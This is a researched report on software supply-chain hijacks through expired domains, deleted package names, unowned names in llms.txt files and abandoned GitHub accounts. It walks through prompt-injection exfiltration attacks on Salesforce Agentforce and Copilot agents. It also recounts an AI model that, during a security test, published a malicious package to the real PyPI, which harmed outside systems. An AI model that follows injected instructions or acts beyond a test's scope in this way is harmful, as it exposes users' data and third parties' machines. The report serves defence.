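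Most of these packages were minor. On average, each had 53,000 downloads in a year, and two or three other packages depended on it directly. But 33 were among the 14,892 most popular packages on npm, and 12,637 packages depended on those 33. A single account may also control many packages. The researchers found 15 expired domains among the maintainers of popular packages that had not changed for two years, and those 15 email addresses could have given access to 899 packages.

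The study may have overcounted exposed accounts. A package's public record keeps the address its maintainer had at the time of publication, even if the maintainer later changes it, and npm warns that searches of this data produce false positives for that reason. Some maintainers will also have had 2FA. Zahan and colleagues reported their findings to npm so that it could check the addresses attached to the accounts.

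A newer case suggests that npm still has the problem, although nobody has proved the cause. On 14 May 2026, somebody used the account of one of node-ipc's twelve maintainers to publish three malicious versions of the package, which is widely used to let programs exchange messages. That maintainer had published nothing on npm for four years and had never released a version of node-ipc. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3744* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the code stole more than 100 categories of sensitive files, including cloud keys and AI tool settings. It ran when a program loaded the package, so turning off install scripts would not have stopped it.

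Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, argues that the attacker probably got in through the maintainer's expired email domain, which had belonged to a software company that apparently no longer exists. A new holder registered the domain on 10 March and set it up to receive mail. Carta didn't see a password reset and says that npm's logs might support a different explanation, such as a stolen session. Snyk (2026), in *Malicious node-ipc versions published to npm in suspected maintainer account compromise*, also treats the expired domain as an unproven lead, and cites reports that date the re-registration to 7 May.

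Both companies sell security tools. Carta's firm had flagged this maintainer's expired domain to its customers 15 days before the attack, so it benefits if the domain turns out to be the cause. It did not detect the malicious code, which it says independent researchers found. Even if the attacker got in another way, an account that had been inactive for four years could still publish a package that many projects relied on. Zahan and colleagues found 645 popular packages in 2021 with no active maintainer.

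### Reuse of deleted package names

JFrog, which sells software supply-chain security, tested what happens when a stranger takes the name of a deleted PyPI package. *Revival Hijack*, published in 2024, describes how JFrog's researchers uploaded a harmless package, deleted it, and published different code under the same name from a second account. Pip showed the second package as an ordinary update to a user who had installed the first, and replaced the first without any warning.

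JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted package names that anyone could claim. More than 22,000 remained after it excluded malware and spam and kept only packages that had been active for more than six months or had over 100,000 downloads. JFrog also reports an average of 309 removals a month. That figure probably covers only the shorter list, because 120,000 removals at that pace would have taken more than 30 years.

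Many of the 22,000 names may have no users left. To protect the most popular ones, JFrog registered dozens of them in May 2024 and uploaded empty packages under those names. The packages were downloaded almost 200,000 times within three months. One package accounts for about 178,000 of these downloads, largely because a plugin for a well-known programming tool was recommending the deleted package instead of a more popular one with a similar name. The next nine most downloaded packages had fewer than 22,000 downloads combined.

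JFrog thinks that an attacker's code would have run in the vast majority of these cases, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The empty packages sent back no data, and mirrors also download new packages, as the ctx case showed. On the other hand, JFrog used a very low version number so that existing installations would not update to its packages. An attacker would have no reason to do this and might reach more machines.

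An attacker used a deleted name in 2024. The owner of pingdomv3, a package for working with a website-monitoring service, published a version on 27 March asking people to stop using it, and deleted the project three days later. Another account claimed the name almost immediately and uploaded the same code, describing it as a redevelopment. On 12 April it released an update with hidden code that ran only on a common type of build server. JFrog detected the update, and PyPI removed the package and barred the name. The attacker's server sent nothing when JFrog contacted it, so the attacker's aim on those machines is unknown. SLSA warns about the same tactic, in which an attacker first distributes a faithful copy of a package and adds malicious code in a later release.

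The owner of pingdomv3 responsibly warned users before deleting the project, but the deletion gave a stranger the chance to take its name. In most such situations, npm advises owners to *deprecate* the package instead, which keeps the name taken and shows a warning to anyone who downloads it. When npm removes a malicious package, it can put an empty placeholder under the name, and Zahan and colleagues found 8,344 of these in 2021. If a stranger obtained a deleted name on npm, the registry's ban on reusing version numbers would not help much, because a new version with a higher number would still look like an update.

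JFrog asked PyPI to ban all reuse of package names. PyPI's security team replied that it already warned owners about the consequences of deleting a package, and that a discussion of stricter rules that began in 2022 was still unresolved. In March 2026, CERT.at reported that other users could still take over the names of removed packages, and described a recent hijack attempt.

### New checks on maintainer accounts

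PyPI has done more about expired email domains. After the ctx attack, Python Security suggested regular checks, but noted that they would mean more work for administrators. PyPI introduced the checks in 2025 and describes them in *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). It uses an outside service to look up the status of each email domain every 30 days. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI marks the addresses at that domain as unverified and stops sending password resets to them.

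PyPI has to check a domain before it becomes available to register, since the ctx attacker took over the account only 12 minutes after registering the maintainer's expired domain. Checking every 30 days should be often enough for most generic domains, because at least 35 days pass between expiry and release. By August 2025 PyPI had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 email addresses, about 1,500 of them in the first large batch. Not all of these would necessarily have led to takeovers, because accounts that have been active since the start of 2024 must have 2FA, and criminals may never have noticed many of the others.

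PyPI says it will not detect a domain that changes hands without expiring, because it assumes both parties agreed to the transfer. Domains that registrars auction before deletion, and some country-code domains with short recovery periods, may go undetected for a similar reason. PyPI's staff can also restore access to an account manually, and may ask for proof from the person's accounts on other services. If those accounts use the same expired domain, its new holder could supply the proof. PyPI therefore advises maintainers to add a second address at a large email provider.

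npm also checks periodically for expired email domains, according to guidance last edited in July 2024. If it finds one, it disables password resets until the user logs in successfully or goes through account recovery. It has made 2FA compulsory for the maintainers of its 500 most important packages, and it planned to extend the rule to every package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependants. Users without 2FA receive a one-time code by email when they log in, which is no help if a stranger controls the mailbox. If Carta is right about node-ipc, the attacker got past whatever checks applied to that account, and the public evidence doesn't show how.

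In June 2026, GitHub announced a further restriction that stops the most important npm accounts from publishing for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a 2FA recovery code. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) says npm also sends an alert to the previous address. The delay and the alert give a maintainer time to react if an intruder changes the account's email address. They help less against someone who holds the maintainer's expired domain, because that person already receives mail at the registered address and does not need to change it.

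Access tokens, the stored keys that let automated systems publish without a person logging in, were another weakness. Some npm tokens could skip 2FA, and GitHub announced in July 2026 that these would lose many of their permissions (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). They can no longer add maintainers or create more tokens, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). GitHub aims to end direct publishing with them in January 2027. After that, a maintainer will have to use 2FA to approve any new version submitted with one of these tokens.

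GitHub encourages maintainers to replace these tokens with *trusted publishing*, in which npm accepts new versions from a particular GitHub project's automated builds. This removes the stored key, but the right to publish now depends on the name of the GitHub project. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October that anyone who claimed certain abandoned project names could publish to more than 1,500 npm packages, which does not mean that anyone hijacked them. GitHub has since changed the system so that unvalidated links between packages and projects expire after 48 hours, according to *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026).

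## An expired domain on Salesforce's trusted list

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep their contacts, sales records and correspondence. Its Agentforce platform lets them build AI agents that work with those records. On 25 September 2025 Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed an Agentforce flaw it named ForcedLeak. Text typed into a public sales form could make an agent send customer data to an expired domain that was still on the trusted list in Salesforce's Content Security Policy. Noma's researchers bought the domain for about five dollars.

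ForcedLeak has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025), which is "critical" on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws. The first score was 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. These scores reflect how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not whether anyone has tried it.

### From a sales form to an outside server

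The form belongs to a feature called Web-to-Lead. Companies use it on their websites or at trade fairs to collect people's details, and Salesforce stores each submission in the CRM as a *lead*, a record of a possible customer. According to Noma's post about the flaw, which Nytro (2025) reposted in *ForcedLeak*, the name fields accepted 40 or 80 characters and the description field accepted 42,000. The description field therefore had room for a long set of instructions.

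Noma's researchers turned on the form for their test and submitted a lead whose description contained instructions for the agent. The instructions had no effect until the researchers, posing as an employee, asked the agent to deal with the lead. The agent received their request and the description together and acted on both, which is prompt injection. It looked up the email addresses of leads in the CRM and put them in the web address of an image in its answer. To display the image, the browser requested that address from Noma's server, which logged the request, including the email addresses. A real employee would not have had to click a suspicious link or open a file for this to happen.

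The Content Security Policy should have blocked the image. Its list of allowed image sources had 22 entries, each a domain or group of domains. Sixteen of them, including the expired domain, contained "salesforce" or "slack" (Salesforce owns the messaging service Slack), so a person reading the list would have had little reason to question the expired one. Its entry was also a wildcard (Willison, 2025), so it covered every subdomain. Noma considered getting past the policy decisive. Otherwise, getting the data out "would have been impossible", according to *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025). That may be true of Noma's method, but researchers later found other ways to get data out of Agentforce.

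Noma doesn't say how long the domain had been available. It was a .com domain, and five dollars is closer to the price of an ordinary registration than of an auction, so it had probably gone through the full deletion process, including the usual weeks of outage. Salesforce apparently didn't notice, perhaps because none of its products still loaded anything from it.

No one has publicly reported a theft through ForcedLeak, and Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had abused the flaw. The domain was unregistered when Noma bought it, so no attacker was using it then, and the purchase kept anyone else from registering it. An earlier attacker would have had to register the domain and then give it up, which is possible but seems unlikely.

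The number of companies at risk is also unknown. Noma says the flaw could have affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, but employees also had to use an agent to process their leads. Noma also warns of altered records and lasting access to connected systems, but the test showed only email addresses being leaked through an image. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform. The company benefits when customers worry about the wider dangers. Salesforce acknowledged the flaw and changed its product, so the central finding doesn't depend on Noma's word alone.

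### Three conditions for the leak

Willison treats ForcedLeak as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is vulnerable to this kind of theft if it reads text from untrusted people, has access to private data and can send information outside. Removing any one of these conditions would have stopped Noma's attack, but each option has different drawbacks and would have left different dangers.

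Noma's instructions reached the agent only because it read text from the form. But a sales agent that can't read messages from strangers is of little use, since most leads come from them. A company could shorten the description field or search submissions for hidden instructions, and Noma recommends checks of this kind. They would stop crude attempts, but an instruction to a model can look like an ordinary sentence from a customer. Salesforce also offers a prompt injection detector. *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, an analysis by the security company PromptArmor, describes the detector as a beta feature and says Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who turn it on.

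The second condition was access to private data, and the agent had more access than the task required. The employee in the test asked about one lead, but the agent could look up others. If it had been able to read only that lead, the attacker could have obtained little more than what they had typed into the form. This restriction would barely have affected the task, though other jobs, such as ranking a week's leads, require many records. Companies can also turn on data masking, which replaces details such as email addresses with placeholders before the text reaches the model. PromptArmor says this prevents a manipulated agent from encoding the real data in a malicious web address.

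Noma found that the agent would answer a general-knowledge question unrelated to Salesforce, and took this as a sign that its limits were weak. Stricter topic limits might have blocked some of Noma's test instructions, but they would not have prevented the leak on their own, because looking up leads was part of the agent's job.

If Salesforce had renewed the domain or removed it from the policy, the browser would have refused to request the image, and the email addresses would have stayed inside the company. The agent would still have followed a stranger's instructions, and might, for example, have given the employee a false answer. Salesforce concentrated on stopping data from leaving, and in its alert described the new control as protection for cases "after a successful prompt injection".

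### The fix and its limits

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. On 8 September, Salesforce began checking the addresses in its agents' output against a list called Trusted URLs. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce also recovered the expired domain, but the published timelines don't include the date.

Recovering the domain closed the route Noma used, and the new check covers many others. An administrator must now approve any outside address that an agent generates or calls, either in the Trusted URLs list or in a particular agent's instructions, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. In the chat window of Salesforce's web app, the software replaces every unapproved address with a fixed marker before the answer appears, according to PromptArmor. It does this for links,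 images and addresses hidden in a page's formatting, so the browser never receives the address and can't request it. Before the change, the agent could pass any address to the browser, and Noma's attack only had to get past the Content Security Policy.

Salesforce said in its alert that the list would "ensure no malicious links are called or generated". But like the Content Security Policy, the check compares only domain names, so an agent's links to an approved domain will still pass after the domain expires and a stranger registers it.

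The software doesn't appear to help administrators notice such a change. Salesforce's technical reference for these entries, *CspTrustedSite*, lists fields for an address, an optional description of up to 255 characters, and settings for where the entry applies and what the browser may load, but none for the domain's owner, its expiry date or the date of the last review. An administrator could write these in the description, but the software wouldn't act on them. Salesforce has rejected malformed addresses since February 2025, but the reference mentions no check on who owns a domain.

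Customers can't review the whole policy in their own Trusted URLs lists, because Salesforce adds addresses that don't appear there. Salesforce says it updates these addresses regularly. The expired domain was probably one of them, since Noma found it in Salesforce's policy under a name that looked like Salesforce's own. If so, a customer who checked every entry on its own list would still have missed it. Noma says Salesforce's new controls ensure that its trusted domains "are appropriately maintained", but doesn't explain how or say whether anybody now tracks renewal dates.

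Administrators also have reasons to approve too much, since an agent's link to a feedback form or help page doesn't work until somebody adds the domain, and a wildcard saves adding each subdomain separately. TechNadu points out that approval applies throughout the company's Salesforce system, including parts unrelated to agents. New entries permit images by default, according to an older version of Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*. An entry made for a text link could therefore also allow the kind of image request that Noma used. PromptArmor advises administrators to turn images off unless an agent needs them, and to avoid wildcards that cover sites where anyone can publish.

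Data can leak through a trusted domain even if its owner never loses it. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses docs.google.com as its example of an address to approve. Google is unlikely to let that domain lapse, but anyone with an account can put documents there, so an entry for the whole host covers strangers' files as well as the company's own.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has had a flaw of this kind. It could fetch any page from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an attacker who got instructions into the agent's context could make it request files from the attacker's own pages there and leak information through the site's download counts. An earlier flaw in Claude Code came from faulty matching and did not require a trusted domain to lapse. According to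 NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether an address began with a trusted domain, so an attacker could register a longer domain with the same beginning.

An organisation can also avoid relying on a list by turning off images and clickable links in agents' answers. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has a setting for this, as Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* explains. The organisation then doesn't have to track who owns each approved domain, at least for this purpose. Users lose useful links as well as harmful ones, so the setting suits an agent that answers questions about holiday allowances better than one that directs customers to product manuals.

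### Other ways out

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed two more flaws, which it called PipeLeak (in Agentforce) and ShareLeak (in Copilot Studio). PipeLeak also began with a public lead form. The agent treated a stranger's text as trusted instructions and emailed lead data out, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). ShareLeak, which has a severity score of 7.5, began with a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and could send customer data to an attacker's email address.

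Neither flaw needed an expired domain. Seven months after the ForcedLeak fix, strangers could still write to the Agentforce agent and the agent could still read the CRM, so an attacker only had to find another way to send the data out. Salesforce's check removes unapproved web addresses from an agent's answers, but it doesn't cover everything the agent does with its tools. PromptArmor makes the same distinction and says tool use needs other defences, such as human approval.

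Salesforce had already started to require human approval for some actions while it was preparing the ForcedLeak fix. Its *Security Advisories* for August 2025 include two lists with a total of ten such actions, including resetting a password, cancelling an order and updating a customer's contact details. Neither list includes sending an email, although according to one advisory the requirement applies to all of Agentforce's standard actions. Claw Times, a little-known site relaying a report by the technology publication VentureBeat, reports that after Capsule's disclosure Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and turned on human confirmation by default for actions that involve email.

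Capsule also recommended manual oversight, but TechTarget mentions criticism that Salesforce's reliance on it undermines the purpose of an autonomous agent. How much the oversight helps depends on how carefully people check. An employee who approves dozens of routine emails a day may not notice that one is going to the wrong address.

Microsoft had fixed ShareLeak in January 2026, about seven weeks after Capsule reported it. Capsule found that data could still leave after the patch, according to Claw Times.

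Another set of Agentforce weaknesses, called SalesBleed and found by the security company Zenity, became public in September 2026. The attack again began with the Web-to-Lead form. This time the data left through DNS requests, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. According to 三村 (2026) in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, the attack required no click from a user and could also make an agent post phishing messages in Slack. Salesforce has fixed the weaknesses.

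Security companies with products to sell made all these discoveries, but Salesforce and Microsoft issued fixes for the flaws in their agents, which supports the basic claims. The April and September cases suggest that customer data could have leaked by another route even if Salesforce had fully controlled every domain on its list. They don't show that the Trusted URLs check itself fails.

When Noma published ForcedLeak, Itay Ravia of the research group Aim Labs called it a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw his group had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and predicted that more would appear in popular agents. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways a hostile email could make Copilot leak data without a click from the user.

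## Documentation that tells agents to install packages nobody owns

A supplier's documentation, though written in good faith, can lead an agent to run a stranger's code if it names a package or domain that nobody owns. Whoever registers the name then decides what the agent downloads. In August 2026, the researcher Alon Hertz and his colleagues reported that coding agents at large companies had installed packages that the team had published under such names.

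### From a text file to an installed package

An llms.txt file summarises a website for language models and agents. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed the format in September 2024. The file usually sits at the top level of a site and contains a title, a short summary and a list of links, each with a note about the page. It is meant to guide a model around the site without making it work through the HTML, according to *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. Some sites also publish a longer version, llms-full.txt, which reproduces the linked pages in full (ai.rud.is, 2026). On a software company's site, either file may include installation commands.

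An llms.txt file has a similar effect to an allowlist when an agent trusts a supplier's website and accepts the package names it finds there. It isn't strictly an allowlist, because no program checks names against it.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to connect an app to a supplier's payment service. The agent looks for the supplier's documentation, fetches a page and adds its text to the model's input. The page includes an instruction to install a package with pip, so the model outputs a request to run that command. The agent may ask the developer for approval, or run the command immediately if the developer has allowed commands of that kind. Pip then downloads whatever the current owner of the package name has published, and the code runs with the developer's permissions.

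Approval is a weak safeguard here, because a developer who checks the command against the supplier's documentation will find that they match. A filter for prompt injection is unlikely to help either, since an ordinary installation command contains no hostile wording. The only problem is that the supplier doesn't control the package name, and that can't be seen from the command or the documentation.

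### The August 2026 study

Hertz's team is from the firm Pandex, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. The team searched 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for llms.txt and llms-full.txt files, and found 8,265. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that 120 of these files, each on a different site, mentioned at least one package or domain with no registered owner. That is about 1.5% of the files and 2% of the domains searched.

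Other accounts give different figures. Tom's Hardware and 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, both report 8,565 files, and 三村 adds that the search started from about 15,000 companies. The two file totals differ by a single digit, so one is probably a copying error, and the rate is nearly the same either way. Tom's Hardware also counts 237 references to names that a stranger could claim, or about two for each affected file. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, counts 227 installation commands, perhaps because some of the references were to domains.

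Some of the 237 unowned names had clearly lapsed, such as expired .dev and .io domains and abandoned subdomains at the hosting services Render, Vercel, Fly and Netlify. Others had probably never had an owner, because the writer had mistyped them or the company hadn't yet published the package. TechRadar also lists renamed and abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation that a language model had made up, but doesn't give a count for each. Lapsed names may make up less than half of the total. The package names came from six registries, including PyPI and npm, so no single registry's rules could explain the problem.

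The researchers then registered some of the unowned names with packages that did nothing except report back when installed. According to 三村, the first report arrived within four minutes from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company, and one from another Fortune 500 company followed within the hour. A few dozen more came from large firms and startups. Each report recorded which programs had started the installation, and these records pointed to Claude, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Nous Research's agent Hermes. The researchers took no data and did not try to keep access to the machines. They have withheld the companies' names while the companies correct their files.

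The records of which programs started the installations are the most valuable part of the study. Without them, a quick response would prove little, because automated systems routinely download new packages. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article by the security company Sophos, describes an accident that shows how quickly this happens. During a security test, Claude found a document that told developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. Claude wrote a malicious package, created an account and uploaded it to the real registry under that name. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems outside the test downloaded it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs PyPI packages to analyse them. The malicious code stole credentials from the scanner and used them to move further into the company's network.

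With download counts alone, Hertz's team could not have ruled out that scanners like that one made most of the downloads. The process records make that much less likely, but they don't show where each agent found the name. An llms-full.txt file repeats the text of ordinary web pages, so the same wrong command may also appear on a page written for people. An agent may have read that page instead, or a developer may have copied the command from it and told the agent to run it.

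In a separate test, researchers gave tasks to five combinations of leading models and settings, using two command-line agent programs. In some runs, the task mentioned only the vendor's name, and the agent found the official documentation and installed one of the previously unregistered packages (三村). An agent can therefore install a stranger's package without the user supplying an address or a command. The test doesn't establish how many of the real installations happened that way.

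It is also unknown how many agents read the affected instructions during the study, or how many of them declined to install the package or found the correct one. A few dozen responses could therefore represent most of the agents that came across the names or a very small fraction. The researchers didn't compare agents with people, so the study doesn't show whether agents are more careless than developers or simply run more commands. Developers also copy commands from official documentation without checking who owns the package, and a plugin's mistaken recommendation accounted for most downloads of JFrog's empty PyPI packages. Hertz has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot confirm that the machines belonged to them.

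### A malicious package with the name of a Clerk command

In one case, somebody had exploited an unowned name before the researchers got to it. Documentation for agents from Clerk, a login software company, included a command that could lead an agent to a malicious npm package unconnected with the company. Installing the package sent information about the machine to an outside server.

The confusion arose from npx, a tool that comes with npm and runs a package's commands. A package and its commands can have different names. If a developer has installed the right package, npx finds the command there. If not, npx can treat the command's name as a package name, fetch that package from the public registry and run it. Clerk's tool had a command whose name Clerk hadn't registered as a package, and a stranger registered it. As in dependency confusion, the same name then referred to Clerk's command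 on a properly set-up machine and to the stranger's package in the public registry.

After the researchers reported the problem, Clerk changed its documentation to specify the package that contains the command. That package's name begins with Clerk's own scope, where strangers can't publish. This simple fix should work reliably for anyone who reads the new version, but it doesn't change copies of the old instructions.

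The Clerk case is the best evidence that attackers are interested in such names. It doesn't show that an agent installed the malicious package, or that the package's author found the name in a file written for agents. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) predicts that attackers will exploit the weakness and compares the possible result to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached many organisations through a tampered software update. The methods are similar, since in both cases a trusted supplier leads its customers to hostile code, but the scale differs. SolarWinds' customers already ran its software and received the update through their normal channel, whereas an unowned name affects only those who follow one particular instruction.

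### Package names that models invent

Some unowned package names exist only because a language model made them up. If such a name ends up in a file that agents read, it can reach many users besides the person who first received it.

Eriksen, who works for the code-security vendor Aikido, reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that GitHub projects contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift, an npm package that nobody had ever published. By the time he registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 projects (the match with the 237 references in Hertz's study is a coincidence). Eriksen concludes that a model had merged two real tools with similar names and purposes, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

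Eriksen traced the name to a single update to one project on 17 October 2025. The update added 47 agent skills written by a language model, apparently without human review, and at least two contained commands with the invented name. Other people then copied the project. About 100 copies kept the skill in the same place, one user put it into more than 30 of their own projects, and there was a Japanese translation. The 237 projects therefore all contain one mistake, copied by people who had no particular reason to look at that line. Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow" because he found no major projects among them.

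Eriksen's package was an empty placeholder. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to registry mirrors and security scanners. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads. He thinks these 12 came from agents following the skills, because interest in such packages usually drops to zero after the first day.

That is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than in Hertz's study. The empty package sent back no information, so a late scanner or a developer curious about the name would have looked the same as an agent in the statistics. It is also unclear who approved the installations. When npx can't find a package on the machine, it asks for permission to install it, and Eriksen writes in one passage that the agent agrees and in another that humans do. The case shows convincingly how an invented name can spread through skill files, but it is weaker evidence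 of how often agents act on one.

The best-known study of how often models invent package names is by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues. They had a range of commercial and open models write code, then checked the packages the code called for against the public registries. The models, especially the open ones, often invented names, and many of those names came back when the researchers repeated a prompt. The repetition matters because a stranger who registers an invented name can exploit it only if it turns up again. But the study dates from 2024 and its rates describe models that wrote code from memory, so they should not be applied to current agents.

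A coding agent in 2026 can search the web or query a registry before it installs a package. *Slopsquatting*, a study by the security vendor TrendAI, found that Claude Code, Codex, and the code editor Cursor with added checking tools reduce the risk of invented packages but don't remove it. The title is a common term for registering package names that models invent. Checking that a package exists doesn't help once a stranger has registered the name. The agent would have to check who published it, which is harder when the documentation gives only a name.

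Improving models doesn't fix old files either. The model that merged the two tool names only had to do it once. A newer agent that would never invent that name can still read it in a skill from 2025 and run the command. The number of invented names in circulation therefore depends on how much unreviewed model output people have published over the years, as well as on how often today's models invent names.

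Some of that output has reached llms.txt files. Common Crawl collected 584,107 of them, including some llms-full.txt files, in July 2026 and found that 1.43%, or more than 8,000, contained traces of a chatbot's answer. The most common trace was an unfilled placeholder for a company name, and 287 files contained citation markers that ChatGPT adds to its answers. People are evidently publishing model output for other models to read without reading it themselves. The count misses files whose authors deleted such traces. Common Crawl also didn't check whether the packages in the files exist, so its figures don't show how many files contain invented names.

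### How often agents read llms.txt files

An unowned name can harm only those who read it, and most llms.txt files are rarely read. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read* (2026) examined 137,210 domains that use the company's web analytics service. About 38,000 of them (28%) had a valid file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. The other 3%, on about 1,100 domains, received roughly 22,000 requests in total.

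Named AI tools made 19.5% of those requests, and the largest group came from programs that audit sites for search rankings. The category that includes coding agents accounted for 2,302 requests in the whole month, some of them from crawlers that collect pages for agents to use later. Ahrefs points out that a program may fetch a file without using it, so even fewer agents may have used the contents.

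Other server logs show the same pattern. Caio Pizzol cites figures from Dries Buytaert, the creator of the website software Drupal. Buytaert's site had 52 requests for llms.txt in a month, all from search-audit tools. The sites hosted by his company, Acquia, received about 5,000 such requests out of 400 million. Pizzol adds that Anthropic's web-fetching tool opens only addresses that the user has given or a search has returned, so it can't request a site's llms.txt file just to see whether it exists. Ahrefs found no AI bots among the requests for llms.txt files that didn't exist, which also suggests that AI tools fetch the file only when something points them to it.

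These findings make it unlikely that agents commonly read llms.txt files and run what they find. The risk is harder to rule out for software documentation, because coding agents have a reason to read it and Claude Code fetched llms.txt files more often than any AI search engine or chat assistant did. Google's John Mueller, quoted by Ahrefs, called the format a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that process developer documentation and said other sites needn't worry about it.

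Most of the files come from other kinds of sites. Common Crawl found that software had used templates to generate about two thirds of the files in its collection, and that the website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. A file that introduces a hairdresser or an online shop doesn't need instructions for installing a package. Such files could go unread while agents still often read software companies' installation guides, so the 97% figure is a poor measure of the risk Hertz studied.

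Ahrefs may also have undercounted how often agents read these files, for two reasons. First, it counted requests only for llms.txt, while Hertz's team also searched llms-full.txt, which is more likely to contain complete installation instructions. Second, almost 15% of the requests came from programs that Ahrefs couldn't identify. Some of these gave only the default name of a common programming tool, and an agent that downloads a page with such a tool would fall into this group. Neither limitation is likely to reduce the 97% to a small number, but they make the count of agent requests less certain.

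Hertz's results are compatible with the traffic figures, because a few dozen installations at a few dozen companies would require far too few requests to show up in an average over 137,000 sites. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) makes this argument about deliberate tampering with llms.txt files: "It needs one agent, acting for one customer, to trust it once." This correctly describes what an attacker needs, but doesn't indicate how often the opportunity arises.

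Deliberate tampering seems to be rare so far. Common Crawl searched its collection for obvious prompt injections and found ten candidates, four of them genuine. Technically skilled people had placed all four on purpose, and they included a joke and a researcher's labelled test. The search relied on lists of suspicious phrases, so it could have missed subtler attempts, and it would not have detected an ordinary command to install a package whose name nobody owns.

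People don't browse llms.txt files and monitoring services don't check them, according to webhosting.today, so a wrong package name can also stay in one for years without anyone complaining. Common Crawl found signs of this neglect when it examined 32 files that listed its crawler as blocked. It could check the actual access rules for 31 of the sites, and none of them blocked the crawler. If a website builder generated the file automatically, the site's owner may not know it exists.

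## Skills, plugins and models fetched from abandoned accounts

People extend AI agents with skills, tools, plugins for the editor the agent works in, and other AI models, all published by strangers. They usually find these in a catalogue. Many catalogues store only a name, a description and a link, while the files stay in the publisher's account on another site, most often GitHub. Each of these entries depends on an account that the publisher may later rename or delete.

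If a publisher renames its GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address, so a skill catalogue's link still works and nobody updates it. If a stranger later claims the old account and project names, people who install the skill from the catalogue get the stranger's files under the original publisher's description.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of possible attacks, lists ways to hijack a skill, including claiming an abandoned account name. Existing users then receive the hostile version as a routine update from a source they already trust, so the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into choosing a look-alike. Users who never update keep the original copy.

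### Skills that lead to seven abandoned projects

In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues counted the skills that a stranger could have taken over in this way. They work at two Austrian universities, so they have less commercial interest in the result than most researchers in this field. They collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces, ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory.

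ClawHub stores the skills it offers, while the other two mainly point to projects on GitHub. Skills.sh doesn't require publishers to log in or submit anything. It lists a skill when somebody downloads it using the site's command-line tool with usage reporting on. A listing there means that someone once downloaded the skill, which is weaker evidence of trust than the deliberate approval behind most allowlists.

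The marketplaces listed 21,800 skills that were no longer in the GitHub projects their entries pointed to. Most of these were probably just broken links, since a developer who moves a folder still owns the account. A stranger can exploit an entry only if the account name is free and GitHub lets its new holder reuse the project name.

To test this, the researchers registered the available account names and checked whether GitHub would accept the old project names, but created no projects. The redirects therefore kept working, and anyone who installed one of the skills during the test still got the original. They have kept the account names so that nobody else can claim them.

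They found seven projects open to takeover, and 121 skills depended on them. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills, from five projects, and SkillsDirectory listed the other 44, from two. Most of the skills had few users. The download counts published by Skills.sh had a median of 25 and a maximum of 2,032. The most popular of the seven projects had 159 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like.

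The 121 skills are about one in a thousand of those listed on the two marketplaces. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only projects with at least five stars, but the projects they skipped are unlikely to have many users. The 121 skills came from only seven projects, so an attacker could have controlled several skills with one account. The study reports no case in which an attacker had done this.

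### Why GitHub's retired names left gaps

GitHub permanently retires the old addresses of popular projects, whether the owner renames the account or deletes it. The seven projects in the study evidently did not qualify.

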